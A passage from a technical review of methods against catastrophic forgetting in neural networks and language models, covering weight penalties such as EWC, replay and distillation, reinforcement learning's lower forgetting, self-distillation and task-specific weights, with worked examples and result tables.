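Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same contrast in a network that learned to read digits with the pixels scrambled differently for each task. Without a penalty, the network forgot the first task. With a plain distance penalty, it forgot much less but could not learn the second task properly. With EWC, it remembered the first task and learned the second. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication with the same title, found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting compared with unprotected training, though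 the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, score weights by what they did during training instead of measuring sensitivity at the end. At each step, the method multiplies a weight's gradient by the change in that weight, which gives the weight's share of the change in the loss. Let ω_i be the total drop in the loss that weight i accounts for over the whole task, and d_i the distance between its first and last values. The importance is

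Ω_i = ω_i / (d_i² + ξ)

summed over the tasks so far, where ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the one-weight example, training on A from w = 1 to w = 0 lowers the loss by 2 over a distance of 1, so Ω is 2 (ignoring ξ). The penalty Ω × w² is then L_A again. Synaptic Intelligence needs no separate pass over the old data, but noise in the gradients tends to inflate ω, so Zenke and colleagues usually set the strength of the penalty below its theoretical value.

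*Memory Aware Synapses* (Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues, 2017) measures a weight's importance by how much the network's output changes when the weight changes, without using the loss. The importance is the average size of the gradient of the squared length of the output with respect to that weight. This needs no labels, so it can use whatever data the model receives after training. Aljundi and colleagues also point out that when a pre-trained weight is already good, it hardly moves during training, so Synaptic Intelligence underestimates its importance.

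They compared the methods on a pre-trained image classifier that learned flowers and then birds, with the task known at test time. Accuracy on flowers dropped by 13.2 points under plain fine-tuning, 2.9 under Synaptic Intelligence, 1.6 under EWC and 0.7 under Memory Aware Synapses. Accuracy on birds was about 3 points lower with each penalty than with fine-tuning. In a sequence of eight tasks, they computed importance from a single kind of flower, as if one user only encountered that kind. The network forgot 2% on that flower and 8% on flowers as a whole, and its accuracy on the last task was 84% instead of 69%. A penalty can therefore be limited to protecting what one user needs, if the importance scores are computed from that user's data.

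### Errors in the importance scores

Keeping only the diagonal discards information about how changes to several weights can cancel out. Suppose the old task has input (1, 1) and target 1, and training leaves the weights at (0.5, 0.5). The new task has input (1, 0) and target 1. The weights (1, 0) solve both tasks, because raising w₁ by 0.5 and lowering w₂ by 0.5 leaves the old output unchanged. But the diagonal penalises changes to each weight separately, so with λ = 1 the model ends at (0.75, 0.5), and its output is off by 0.25 on both tasks.

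The full table would solve the problem, but it has p² entries for p weights, or a billion billion for a model with a billion weights. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) uses only the diagonal for this reason. One compromise is a rank-1 Fisher, which approximates the table with a single list of p numbers. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes this for image generators.

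Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the diagonal by adding random noise to the weights of a network that had learned an Atari video game. Noise that mostly spared the weights with high F_i did less damage than noise spread evenly, so F_i did help identify the weights that mattered. But noise confined to directions where F predicted no effect did as much damage as the noise that mostly spared high-F_i weights. They concluded that EWC was overconfident that some weights didn't matter. Their EWC network learned several of ten games in sequence, while a network without the penalty never learned more than one. This overconfidence may be why the EWC network still fell short of ten separate networks.

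Many programs introduce a different error by computing F_i from the correct answer for each old example instead of from answers drawn from the model's probabilities. In the one-weight example, the gradient of L_A at w = 0 is zero, so this "empirical" Fisher is 0 and gives task A no protection. Classifiers have a milder form of the problem. If a two-class model gives the correct class probability p, the example's contribution is proportional to (1 − p)² in the empirical Fisher and to p(1 − p) in the true one. At p = 0.99 these are 0.0001 and 0.0099. Both versions protect an example less as the model learns it better, but the empirical version's protection falls much faster.

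van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five ways of computing F_i. The cheapest, and probably the most widely used, squares the summed gradient of a whole batch instead of each example's own gradient. On ten classes of small photographs, learned as five pairs with the pair known at test time, the results were as follows.

| How F is computed | Final accuracy | Training time |
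|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 69.5% | 627 s |
| Batch gradients, correct answers | 83.4% | 667 s |
| Each example, correct answer | 83.3% | 817 s |
| Each example, one answer drawn from the model | 83.8% | 817 s |
| Every possible answer, 500 examples | 84.6% | 668 s |
| Every possible answer, all examples | 84.9% | 972 s |

All five versions help a great deal, and the best and worst differ by less than two points. Van de Ven advises saving time by using fewer examples rather than a cruder formula.

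Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, address the vanishing importance scores by reversing the sign of the network's output scores before computing F. A confident correct answer then looks like a confident mistake and produces a large gradient. They also find that Memory Aware Synapses has the opposite problem and overestimates the importance of some weights. It uses raw output scores, so a large negative score for a class the model has firmly ruled out makes the weights behind that score look important, although changing them would hardly affect any probability.

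In *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, Wiest (2026) divides each example's contribution to the importance scores by the squared size of its gradient at the output, so that well-learned and badly learned examples count about equally. In one experiment, on a small network trained with 5% of the labels flipped, the mislabelled examples supplied 78% of the total importance under ordinary EWC and 5% after the correction.

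### Setting the strength

No single value of λ works everywhere. In van de Ven's digit experiments, EWC needed a λ orders of magnitude larger with batch gradients than with the exact Fisher, though both versions could reach about 99%. Van de Ven and Tolias got 98.6% from EWC on digit pairs with the pair known, because they set λ several orders of magnitude higher than was usual. Several recent papers had reported much worse results on the same test. Telling two digits apart is easy, so the gradients after training are tiny and so is F, and λ has to be large to compensate.

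The strength of the penalty depends on how F is rescaled as well as on λ, so copying a value of λ from another paper is close to guessing. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) applies online EWC to a language model and scales each task's Fisher values so that their average matches the first task's. Scaling them to an average of 1 instead would have changed the effective strength of the penalty by several orders of magnitude.

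Researchers usually pick λ by trying many values. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018) reports a separate search for each method in each of the three settings. But measuring how much the model forgets at a given λ requires testing it on the old tasks, and the method is meant to work without their data. Aljundi and colleagues avoided this by fixing λ at 1 for Memory Aware Synapses, though they had to vary it for EWC and Synaptic Intelligence.

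### Long sequences and new classes

Every task adds to the summed importance, so the weights become harder to move. If t old tasks each have curvature 1 for some weight and λ is 1, a new task with the same curvature moves the weight only 1/(t + 1) of the way to its own best value, which is half the way after one task and a tenth after nine. This is a fair compromise for one weight that all the tasks share, but it also means that a long-running model learns less and less. *NORACL* (2026) derives the same kind of decline for a fixed-size network under EWC, where the share of new information that the network can store falls as a power of the number of tasks. A decay factor keeps the model learning by letting it forget old tasks. With γ = 0.9, the summed curvature never exceeds 10, so a new task can always move the weight at least an eleventh of the way.

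These methods have long done worst in class-incremental learning, because a penalty on the weights cannot train a network to distinguish classes it never saw together. In the 2019 comparison by van de Ven and Tolias, EWC, online EWC and Synaptic Intelligence all failed in this setting, scoring 20% on the ten digits. In the domain-incremental setting, they scored 64% to 65%, against 59% without a penalty.

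The same three methods did well on scrambled digits. They scored 94% to 95% on ten scramblings, against 79% without protection, when the network did not have to identify which scrambling applied. The likely reason is that the network used largely different weights for each task in its early layers. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had found that the Fisher values of two tasks overlapped little in those layers when the scrambling was extensive.

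Liu and Chang ran the class-incremental test in 2026 on 100 classes of small photographs, split into 5, 10 or 20 equal tasks, with no stored examples. A network that got everything right on the last task and everything wrong on the others would score 20%, 10% or 5%, respectively.

| Final accuracy | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 17.80% | 10.62% | 5.48% |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 13.10% | 9.91% | 7.98% |
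| Online EWC | 26.13% | 17.45% | 11.52% |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 29.45% | 23.41% | 13.24% |
| EWC with reversed scores | 46.89% | 29.41% | 18.00% |

Ordinary EWC retained almost nothing. Reversing the scores more than doubled its accuracy, but the improved method still got fewer than one picture in five right after twenty tasks. The comparison may somewhat overstate the benefit of the correction, because Liu and Chang built on PyCIL, one of the code libraries that van de Ven says use the batch shortcut.

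### Tests on language models

At the scale of a language model, EWC needs a lot of memory and computation. Training has to keep two extra numbers for every weight, its old value and its importance. For a model with 3 billion weights at two bytes each, that adds 12 gigabytes to the model's 6. Computing the exact Fisher is impractical because it would need a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the text. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) avoids this computation by reusing the record of squared gradients that optimisers such as Adam already keep. In three sequences of image tasks, with the task known, this substitute worked slightly better than the Fisher itself, and both clearly beat a penalty that treated all weights alike.

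Wiest trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, on three tasks in sequence: judging the stance of Chinese texts, classifying statements from the US central bank, and answering science questions.

| Method | Final average score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 0.576 | 0.114 |
| EWC | 0.597 | 0.076 |
| EWC with reversed scores | 0.597 | 0.078 |
| EWC with examples counting equally | 0.594 | 0.082 |
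| The same, with extra weight on unusual examples | 0.627 | 0.005 |

EWC removed about a third of the forgetting and raised the final score by two points. Neither correction of the vanishing scores improved on it. The last version, which gives more weight to examples whose gradients point in a new direction, nearly eliminated forgetting. These figures come from the best-performing configuration of each method. Wiest also ran a stricter test that chose λ on separate validation data and tried all six orders of three tasks, with arithmetic problems in place of the central bank statements. Ordinary EWC and the version with equally weighted examples performed about the same. In the same test on image classification, equal weighting scored 2.0 points higher than ordinary EWC.

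Liu and Chang trained a smaller model that answers questions about pictures on four tasks in sequence. With ordinary EWC, accuracy on the first task fell from 67.9% to 18.7%. On the second, which asks whether a sentence about two photographs is true, it fell from 72.9% to 52.1%, barely better than guessing. With reversed scores, accuracy ended at 33.6% on the first task and 66.5% on the second, and the model learned the new tasks just as well. In Wiest's test on a pre-trained image classifier, the same correction scored 56.9%, below ordinary EWC's 59.8%.

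The newer tests change the assessment of EWC only a little. They show that many older results understate what EWC can do, because of how the programs computed F, and that a penalty can reduce forgetting in a model with billions of weights. But the gain on language is modest, the sequences are short, and Wiest left replay and distillation out of the comparison. Wiest also points out that EWC reduces a whole task to one fixed list of importance scores, and none of the corrections changes this. The scores are averaged over all inputs, so they can miss a weight that matters greatly to a few of them, and they go out of date as the weights move. Guo and colleagues group these methods with another kind of retention term, which penalises changes in the model's outputs and leaves the weights free to move.

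## Replay, distillation and training on the model's own outputs

A penalty on the weights controls a model's answers only indirectly. In the example where the diagonal penalty failed, the weights started at (0.5, 0.5) and never reached (1, 0), which solves both tasks. If the retention term penalised changes in the old output, w₁ + w₂, instead of changes in each weight, moving to (1, 0) would incur no penalty and training would get there. But this method needs old inputs, or some substitute for them, to compute the old outputs.

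### KL divergence

The usual measure of how far a model's answers have moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If the old model gives answer i the probability p_i and the new model gives it q_i, then

KL(p‖q) = the sum, over all answers i, of p_i × log(p_i / q_i)

The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If the old model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the new model gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2 = 0.37 nats.

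Swapping the two models gives a divergence of 0.51, so the direction matters. The forward divergence, KL(old‖new), becomes very large if the new model almost never gives an answer that the old one often gave. The reverse divergence, KL(new‖old), becomes very large if the new model often gives an answer that the old one almost never gave.

Distillation trains one model (the student) to match the probabilities of another (the teacher) by lowering the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. In a language model, these are the probabilities each model gives for the next token at every position in a text.

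### The old model as teacher

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, avoided the need for old data by using the new task's pictures for both purposes. Before training, the old network processes every new picture, and the computer records the probabilities it gives to the old classes. The computer then adds output units for the new classes and trains those units alone for a while. Finally it trains the whole network on

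L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ × L_old(θ)

where L_old is smallest when the network still gives the recorded probabilities for the old classes. Before comparing them, the computer takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. This turns 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 into 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, so the small probabilities, which show what the old network found similar, have more influence.

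Li and Hoiem started with a network that scored 57.0% on 1,000 classes of object and taught it 200 species of bird.

| Method | Objects (old) | Birds (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 50.9% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning, a tenth of the step size in the shared layers | 52.2% | 54.9% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| Shared layers frozen | 57.0% | 52.5% |
| Training on old and new pictures together | 55.3% | 56.6% |

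Distillation reduced the drop in accuracy on objects from 6.1 points to 2.3, and the network learned the birds slightly better than with plain fine-tuning. Li and Hoiem think keeping the old outputs steady also stops the network from fitting accidental details of a small new dataset. The method stores no old pictures and takes a little longer than fine-tuning, because each new picture passes through the shared layers once for both losses.

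Distillation on the new pictures works badly when they are unlike the old ones. After the same network learned handwritten digits this way, its accuracy on objects was 7.3 points lower, compared with 0.1 points lower after training on old and new pictures together. Keeping the network's answers steady on pictures of digits does little to preserve its answers on pictures of dogs.

### A small store of old examples

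Replay trains on real inputs saved from earlier training. In its plain form, each training step adds the loss on a few of these stored examples to the loss on the new ones. *iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016) combined replay with distillation to teach a network 100 classes of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, a few classes at a time. It stored at most 2,000 photographs in total, so each class ended up with 20. Uncompressed, the 2,000 photographs take about 6 megabytes.

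iCaRL chooses the pictures to store for each class one at a time, always adding the picture that brings the average features of the chosen set closest to the average for the whole class. Features are the numbers that the network computes just before its output layer. When new classes need space, iCaRL drops the pictures it chose last. It classifies a new picture by finding the class whose stored pictures have average features closest to the new picture's, instead of using the output layer. The output weights of old classes go out of date as the features change, but the averages can be recomputed from the stored pictures.

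Rebuffi and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. They measured accuracy on all classes seen so far, averaged over the stages of training.

| Method | 2 new classes at a time | 10 at a time | 50 at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, no stored pictures | 11.7% | 44.4% | 64.5% |
| Stored pictures, no distillation, ordinary output layer | 57.0% | 58.1% | 61.5% |
| Stored pictures, no distillation, classification by averages | 57.6% | 59.9% | 65.3% |
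| iCaRL | 57.0% | 64.1% | 68.6% |

Distillation alone nearly fails when classes arrive two at a time. One likely reason is that each stage's teacher is the network from the previous stage, which has already forgotten some of what it learned. When the network also replays stored pictures, distillation helps if classes arrive in larger groups, but if they arrive two at a time, plain replay does as well as the full method.

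Plain replay has been hard to beat since. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) describes it as performing very well against more sophisticated algorithms, and Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, found that it consistently outperformed newer methods in the three settings of incremental learning. They improved on it by storing the network's raw output scores with each example. If z is the list of scores stored for an old input x, and h(x) the list that the network gives now, training minimises

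L_new + α × the average, over stored examples, of ‖z − h(x)‖²

Under mild assumptions, matching the stored scores has the same effect as minimising the KL divergence. The scores hold more information than the correct label, such as the fact that a certain 2 looks rather like a 3. Buzzega and colleagues fill the store by a rule that gives every example seen so far the same chance of being kept, so the method doesn't need to know where one task ends and the next begins. It beat the other methods in most of their tests, and it beat weight penalties by a wide margin, which they attribute to the penalties' estimates of each weight's importance going out of date. Learning without Forgetting did worse on average than the weight penalties.

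With ten classes, storing the scores adds ten numbers per example. A language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens produces 128,000 scores at every position in a text, which take up 256 kilobytes at two bytes each. The scores for about 8,000 tokens of text would take as much space as a model with a billion weights, so it is usually more practical to keep a copy of the old model and recompute them.

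A store also keeps raw data, and Rebuffi and colleagues left the case where privacy rules forbid this to future work.

### Using the store to check each update

Training repeatedly on a small store can overfit it. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato therefore used stored examples only to test whether an update would do harm. Their method, Gradient Episodic Memory, computes the gradient g on the new examples and a gradient g_k on the stored examples of each old task k. It accepts the update if

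g · g_k ≥ 0 for every old task k

because a small step against g then shouldn't raise any old loss. Otherwise it replaces g with the nearest vector that meets all the conditions. Old losses may still fall, which distillation would discourage by holding the old answers fixed.

In the two-weight model, training on task A (input (1, 0), target 1) leaves the weights at (1, 0). A's gradient is zero there, so the method doesn't change the first step on task B (input (1, 1), target 0), which moves the weights to (0.9, −0.1). A's gradient is now (−0.1, 0) and B's is (0.8, 0.8). Their dot product is negative (−0.08), so the method removes the part of B's gradient that opposes A's, leaving (0, 0.8). After that, only w₂ changes, and training ends at (0.9, −0.9). The model then outputs 0.9 on A, compared with 0.5 without protection. The remaining error comes entirely from the first step.

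On the twenty rotated-digit tasks, the method reached 86% accuracy after one pass through each, compared with 53% for unprotected training, and backward transfer was +0.05. On 100 classes of photographs, accuracy rose from 48.7% with 200 stored pictures to 65.4% with 5,120.

The main drawback is having to compute a gradient for every old task at every step. Training on the rotated digits took 135 seconds instead of 11, though EWC took 169. *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization* (2019) describes a variant that needs less computation because it checks only the average loss over all old tasks, but it gives less protection to any single one. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) points out that each old task adds a condition, so after many tasks few directions remain in which the network can learn anything new. According to Buzzega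 and colleagues, methods of this kind improve on plain replay when the network trains on only a small part of the data, such as 1,000 examples per task, but are not consistently better without that restriction.

Replay has also given modest gains in large language models. Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion weights on general instructions, then school mathematics, then competition mathematics. Replaying a fixed share of old examples raised the average score by only 0.5 to 0.7 points, while their method raised it by 1.9 to 2.4 points. Their method estimates how quickly the model is forgetting each example, replays the most weakly retained ones more often, and gradually lengthens the gaps between replays.

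### Old data from the model itself

A language model can write text that resembles its own training data, so it can supply its own old examples. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested this by freezing a copy of the model before each new task, sampling text from the copy and training on

L = L_new + λ × L_replay

where L_replay is a loss on the sampled text. They stored no old examples and gave the copy no instructions about what to write.

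Their simplest test took a model with 2 million weights and trained it on four tasks in sequence, all using three-digit numbers: adding two numbers, reversing the digits, sorting the digits, and adding modulo 1000, which keeps only the last three digits of the sum. With ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed completely as the model learned each new one. When the model also replayed its own samples, it forgot nothing.

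Marek and colleagues compared two versions of L_replay. One is the ordinary next-token loss, which treats each token of the sampled text as the correct answer. The other is the forward KL divergence from the frozen copy, which compares the probabilities of every possible next token. On text that the copy wrote itself, the two have the same gradient on average, because

KL(old‖new) = average of log p_old − average of log p_new

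over text drawn from the old model. The first average doesn't depend on the new weights, and the second, with its minus sign, is the next-token loss. But the next-token loss is noisier. If the old model gives "Ohio" a probability of 0.6 and "Texas" 0.4, and the sample happens to contain "Texas", that example pushes the model towards "Texas" alone, and only many samples restore the balance. The KL version uses 0.6 and 0.4 at once.

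A model with 205 million weights learned first from 30 billion tokens of general text and then from 10 million tokens of mathematics. It forgot least with the KL version and only slightly more with the next-token version. The model's own samples reduced forgetting as much as real pretraining text did.

The choice of loss mattered much more for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model with about a billion weights. Marek and colleagues trained it on some 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. A chat model normally replies to users, and it is hard to collect prompts that cover everything it knows. So they gave the model only the marker that opens a text, and it wrote passages like those in its pretraining data, such as the start of an article on the history of Cinderella. Llama's original training data is not public, so they also tried the public training data of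 another model, OLMo 3, as a substitute.

Marek and colleagues measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning improved the model's Verilog but lowered these scores. The KL version prevented nearly all of the forgetting with either source of text, but the next-token loss on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than no replay. They suggest that the next-token loss forced the model to learn another body of text, whereas the KL version only required its predictions to stay the same.

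In most of these experiments the replay batch was a quarter the size of the batch of new data, so replay adds a moderate amount of computation to training. The KL version also has to run the frozen copy, which takes as much storage as the model. Replaying generated text avoids storing users' data, but the text can still contain passages that the model memorised, so some privacy concerns remain.

### When the model has no room left

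Replay can't prevent forgetting if the model is too small to hold both the old and the new. Earlier work estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per weight, so one with 6 million weights can hold about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. Marek and colleagues trained such a model on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish, or 17,000 tokens per weight, and then trained it further on Spanish with a KL penalty. Its Spanish improved only when its English got worse, and the strength of the penalty only changed how much English it lost for a given gain in Spanish. A model of the same kind that had seen only 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish with no loss of English.

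They then varied the size of the model and the length of pretraining separately. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target loss on Spanish but forgot a great deal of English. With a strong penalty, the small or long-trained models failed to reach the target within 100 passes through the data. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less, though replay made a bigger difference than size.

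This complicates local adaptation on small devices. To make a model cheap to run, companies keep it small and train it on up to 60,000 tokens per weight. A model that fits on a phone may therefore have little spare capacity. The Llama result suggests that a model with a billion weights can still have enough to learn a programming language. But Marek and colleagues ran most of their capacity tests on models of 46 million weights or fewer, and they inferred capacity from size and training loss without measuring it directly.

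### The learning rate

The learning rate also affects forgetting. Marek and colleagues trained small models on English until all had the same loss, then on Spanish until all reached that loss again. The models forgot less if the learning rate was high during pretraining and low during fine-tuning. A high rate in pretraining tends to lead to flat regions of the loss, which fits the earlier finding that flatness around the old solution reduces forgetting.

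Below a certain point, halving the fine-tuning learning rate doubles the number of steps without further reducing forgetting. Replay allows a high rate without the forgetting that a high rate normally causes. Marek and colleagues put old and new text in the same batch and reached the target in much less time.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

In supervised fine-tuning, a model trains on answers that somebody else supplies. In reinforcement learning, it writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Training on the model's own current outputs is called on-policy training.

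In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a chat model with 3 billion weights. They trained it separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and tested it after each on six benchmarks of other abilities. Because settings such as the learning rate change how much a model learns and forgets, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs. As the models improved at their new task, their scores on the other benchmarks barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning. The fall was steepest after training on mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses on the other benchmarks. The pattern was similar in a robot-control model that learned to pick up a can.

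To find out why, the researchers built a smaller problem that they could run hundreds of times. They trained a small network on pictures of digits and clothing, then on the digits alone, and measured what it forgot about clothing. The digit task was to say whether the number was even or odd, and any even digit counted as correct for an even number. Many different probability distributions over the digits therefore solved the task perfectly. In supervised training, the labels arbitrarily fixed one of them, for example by labelling every even number 0.

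Forgetting correlated with the forward KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned network, measured on the new task alone. A single curve fitted both ways of training, with an R² of 0.96 (1 would mean the curve accounts for all the variation). The size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting less well, with an R² of 0.34, or 0.58 when weighted by Fisher information as in EWC. Changes in the network's internal activations had an R² of at most 0.55. In the language models, the relationship with KL divergence was clear but looser, with an R² of 0.71.

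This correlation could have another cause, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested it with supervised labels chosen to keep the divergence as small as possible. Suppose the original network, shown an even number, gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.18 and the odd digits 0.1 in total. The closest distribution that is always correct gives each even digit 0.2, and its reverse divergence from the original is −log 0.9, or 0.11 nats. Always answering 0 is just as correct but has a divergence of 1.71 nats.

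Supervised training on these "oracle" labels forgot less than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers written by a network that had already been through reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. So reinforcement learning's advantage comes from the answers it leads to, and other training methods can have it too. Its answers stay close to the original model's because it can only reinforce what the model already sometimes writes. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions that real networks don't generally meet, reinforcement learning converges to the perfect solution that diverges least from the starting model.

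The KL divergence on the new task is practical for local adaptation because a phone can compute it from its owner's text alone. It probably doesn't fully explain forgetting, though. With replay, a model's answers can change greatly on new text while staying steady on old text, so the model could probably diverge greatly on the new task and forget little. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no explanation of the mechanism. They also found that Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion weights all faced the same trade-off under supervised fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues found an advantage for larger models, but they compared models with equal pretraining loss, while the larger Qwen models began with better general abilities.

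### A rival explanation

In a longer test, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-weight visual question-answering model on seven tasks in sequence, as described in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that *RL's Razor* also used for its language models.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
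|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on the seven tasks at the end | 54.0% | 60.0% |
| Average drop from each task's best accuracy | 10.4 points | 2.3 points |
| Hard general-knowledge test (47.5% before training) | 30.6% | 48.3% |
| Questions about pathology images (21.8% before training) | 62.2% | 41.3% |

GRPO came close to the 62.9% that supervised training reached with all seven tasks mixed together. In a shorter sequence with a smaller model, it also forgot less than supervised training with a quarter of replayed data, with an average drop of 0.4 points compared with 2.8. But it learned much less about pathology, a subject the original model knew poorly. A different reinforcement method, ReMax, lost 12.1 points on the general-knowledge test, so training on the model's own answers doesn't always protect general knowledge. Lai and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for supervised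 training than for reinforcement learning, which probably widened the gap. This is less of a concern with *RL's Razor*, which tried many learning rates for both.

GRPO usually includes a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference model, and Lai and colleagues checked whether this explained the result. Average accuracy without the penalty was 59.5%, almost the same as with it, but training became unstable and they had to restart it several times. They attribute the result to GRPO updating the model selectively. GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. If 2 of 8 answers are right, each right one gets a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 8 are right, or all 8 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model doesn't change. Supervised training pushes the model towards the given answer every time, even when the question is far too hard for it.

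According to *RL's Razor*, an earlier version of this work attributed reduced forgetting to the wrong answers that reinforcement learning also learns from. Shenfeld and colleagues responded with a test on the chemistry task, training with either the model's own answers or outside answers, each with and without wrong answers as negative examples. Training on the model's own answers caused little forgetting and training on outside answers caused more, whether or not negative examples were included.

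Selective updating is harder to separate from staying close to the original model, because reinforcement learning stays close partly by not updating on questions the model never answers correctly. The oracle-label test favours the KL account, however, since supervised training on those labels updated the network on every example and still forgot less than reinforcement learning. Neither account implies that reinforcement learning prevents forgetting entirely, and *CFA* (2026) proposes a way to reduce the forgetting it causes.

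### Learning from examples in the model's own words

Reinforcement learning needs a program that can score answers, but often only examples of good answers are available. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, turn such examples into on-policy training by using one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the question, an example answer and a request to answer in its own way. The student sees only the question and writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards the teacher's. In theory the loss is the reverse KL divergence, but forward KL worked best in practice, with a running average of the student's weights as the teacher.

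The method needs a teacher that is good at the task and stays close to the original model. On the tool-use task, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model solved 42% of problems unaided and all of them when it saw the example answers. In the teacher's role, its answers were 0.68 nats from the original model's, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning moved the model 1.26 nats.

When the same model learned chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning in sequence, it kept each skill as it learned the next. With supervised fine-tuning, its accuracy on each task dropped when it moved on to another. Training on answers the teacher had written in advance worked less well than training on the student's own answers, so a good teacher isn't enough.

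Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues also taught the model facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which could not have been in its earlier training data. Some test questions were directly about these facts, and others required using them indirectly, for example to work out which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
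|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles themselves | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Giving the model the right article with each question | 91% | 100% |

Reinforcement learning would struggle to teach a model a fact it never guesses, because the model would never be rewarded for it. Self-distillation avoids this problem by giving the teacher model the answer.

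Self-distillation also helps models that reason at length before answering. Olmo-3-7B-Think was trained on medical questions that came with answers but no reasoning. With supervised fine-tuning, its score fell from 31.2% to 23.5% and it began writing shorter answers. With self-distillation, its score rose to 43.7% and its answers stayed nearly as long as before.

The method stores no old data, but it takes about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long, because the student writes answers during training. The student also sometimes copies phrases that make sense only for the teacher, such as "Based on the text". Some forgetting remains. The method works poorly when the new behaviour is very different from the old, for example when a model that answers directly has to learn to write out its reasoning.

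Self-distillation is also weaker in small models, which learn less from an example in the prompt and so make poor teachers. On the chemistry task, it beat supervised fine-tuning by seven points in a 14-billion-weight model and by four in a 7-billion one, but did worse than supervised fine-tuning in a 3-billion one. *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) addresses this by using a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher, which rewrites each example answer in its own words.

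## Limiting which parameters can change

Replay and self-distillation reduce forgetting only through the data and the loss, so training can still change every weight. Other methods restrict the weight changes directly. Some give each task its own weights, and others share weights across tasks but limit the directions in which they can change.

### Separate weights for each task

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, start with an ordinary network, which they call a column, and train it on the first task. For the second task they freeze that column and add another with random weights. Each layer of the new column takes input from the layer below it in both columns:

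h_i(new) = f(W h_(i−1)(new) + U h_(i−1)(old))

Here h_i is the list of numbers that layer i produces, W holds the new column's weights, U holds the weights of the connections from the old column, and f is a simple fixed function. The new column has no connections back to the old one, so the answers on the first task can't change. A third column takes input from both earlier ones.

The new column can also use what the old one learned. Rusu and colleagues tested this on video games, scoring each method as a percentage of the score of a network trained on the new game from scratch. On altered versions of Pong, two-column networks averaged 209% and ordinary fine-tuning 181%. On Atari games they were about equal, at 132% and 133%. In three-dimensional mazes the averages were 491% and 235%, but the medians were 115% and 112%, so a few mazes account for most of that gap.

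The drawback is that the network grows by a column with each task. Ten tasks need ten columns, and the tenth takes input from the other nine. Rusu and colleagues compress the old columns' outputs before passing them on, so the connections into each new column have roughly as many weights as one column. They also found that the network uses only a fraction of each added column, and that this fraction shrinks as columns accumulate.

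*PackNet* (2017) fits several tasks into a network of fixed size by pruning, or setting the least useful weights to zero. After each task, it prunes the network, freezes the weights that remain and trains the freed ones on the next task. A mask for each task records which weights that task uses. This lets every layer adapt to a new task with little loss on earlier ones. But each task leaves fewer free weights for the next. If every task keeps half of the weights that are still free, the first gets half the network and the fifth about 3%, although later tasks can also use the frozen weights.

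Both methods need the task's identity at test time to choose the right column or mask, so they solve the task-incremental setting but not the two harder ones. This requirement is not a problem on a phone that serves a single owner.

### Moving only where old answers stay the same

*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) shares all the weights between tasks, but removes from each update the part that would change old answers. *ORFit* (2022) gives the reasoning behind it. The gradient of a model's output on some input is the direction in which moving the weights changes that output fastest. A small step at right angles to this direction leaves the output as it was. If g is the gradient of the new loss, the method moves along

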